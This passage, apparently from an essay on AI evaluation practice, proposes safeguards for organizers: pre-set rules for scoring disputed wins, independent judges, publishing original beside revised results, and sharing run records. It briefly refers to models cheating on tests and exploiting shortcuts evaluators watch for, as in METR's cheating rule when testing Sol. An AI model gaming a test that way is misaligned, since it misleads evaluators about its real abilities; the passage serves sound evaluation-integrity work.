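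### Safeguards that organizers could use

Before the first run, organizers could write down:

- what ability the test is for, and which features of the test they already know to be artificial
- how they will score a disputed win unless there is a strong reason to do otherwise
- who will decide, and what that person may know about the result
- what will trigger a review, including a random sample of ordinary wins and failures

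The participant doesn't need to see all of this. Organizers can state the important rules in the instructions and give an outsider a dated copy of the full document. This would avoid hinting to a model which shortcut the evaluators are watching for. METR already had a standard rule for cheating when it tested Sol, so nobody can reasonably accuse it of choosing the lowest estimate after seeing all three.

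An outside judge is most useful for deciding what a result means. Control can't wait for a committee during a live exercise, but somebody with no stake in the concepts being tested could decide later, from the records, whether a refloated fleet would have survived. If a company hires the judge, the contract should allow the judge to publish unfavorable conclusions and to disclose which questions were off limits.

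Whatever the judge decides, the organizer should publish the original result beside the revised one, along with the reason for the change and the number of runs it affected. Kirgis and colleagues also want developers to release the records of the runs. Some records contain trade secrets, private data or answers that would spoil the test, so they suggest removing sensitive details or giving access only to independent evaluators. Other people could then apply a different rule to the same runs. The public had to wait until 2024 for the naval officer's rescoring of Millennium Challenge, and by then the command that ran the exercise no longer existed.
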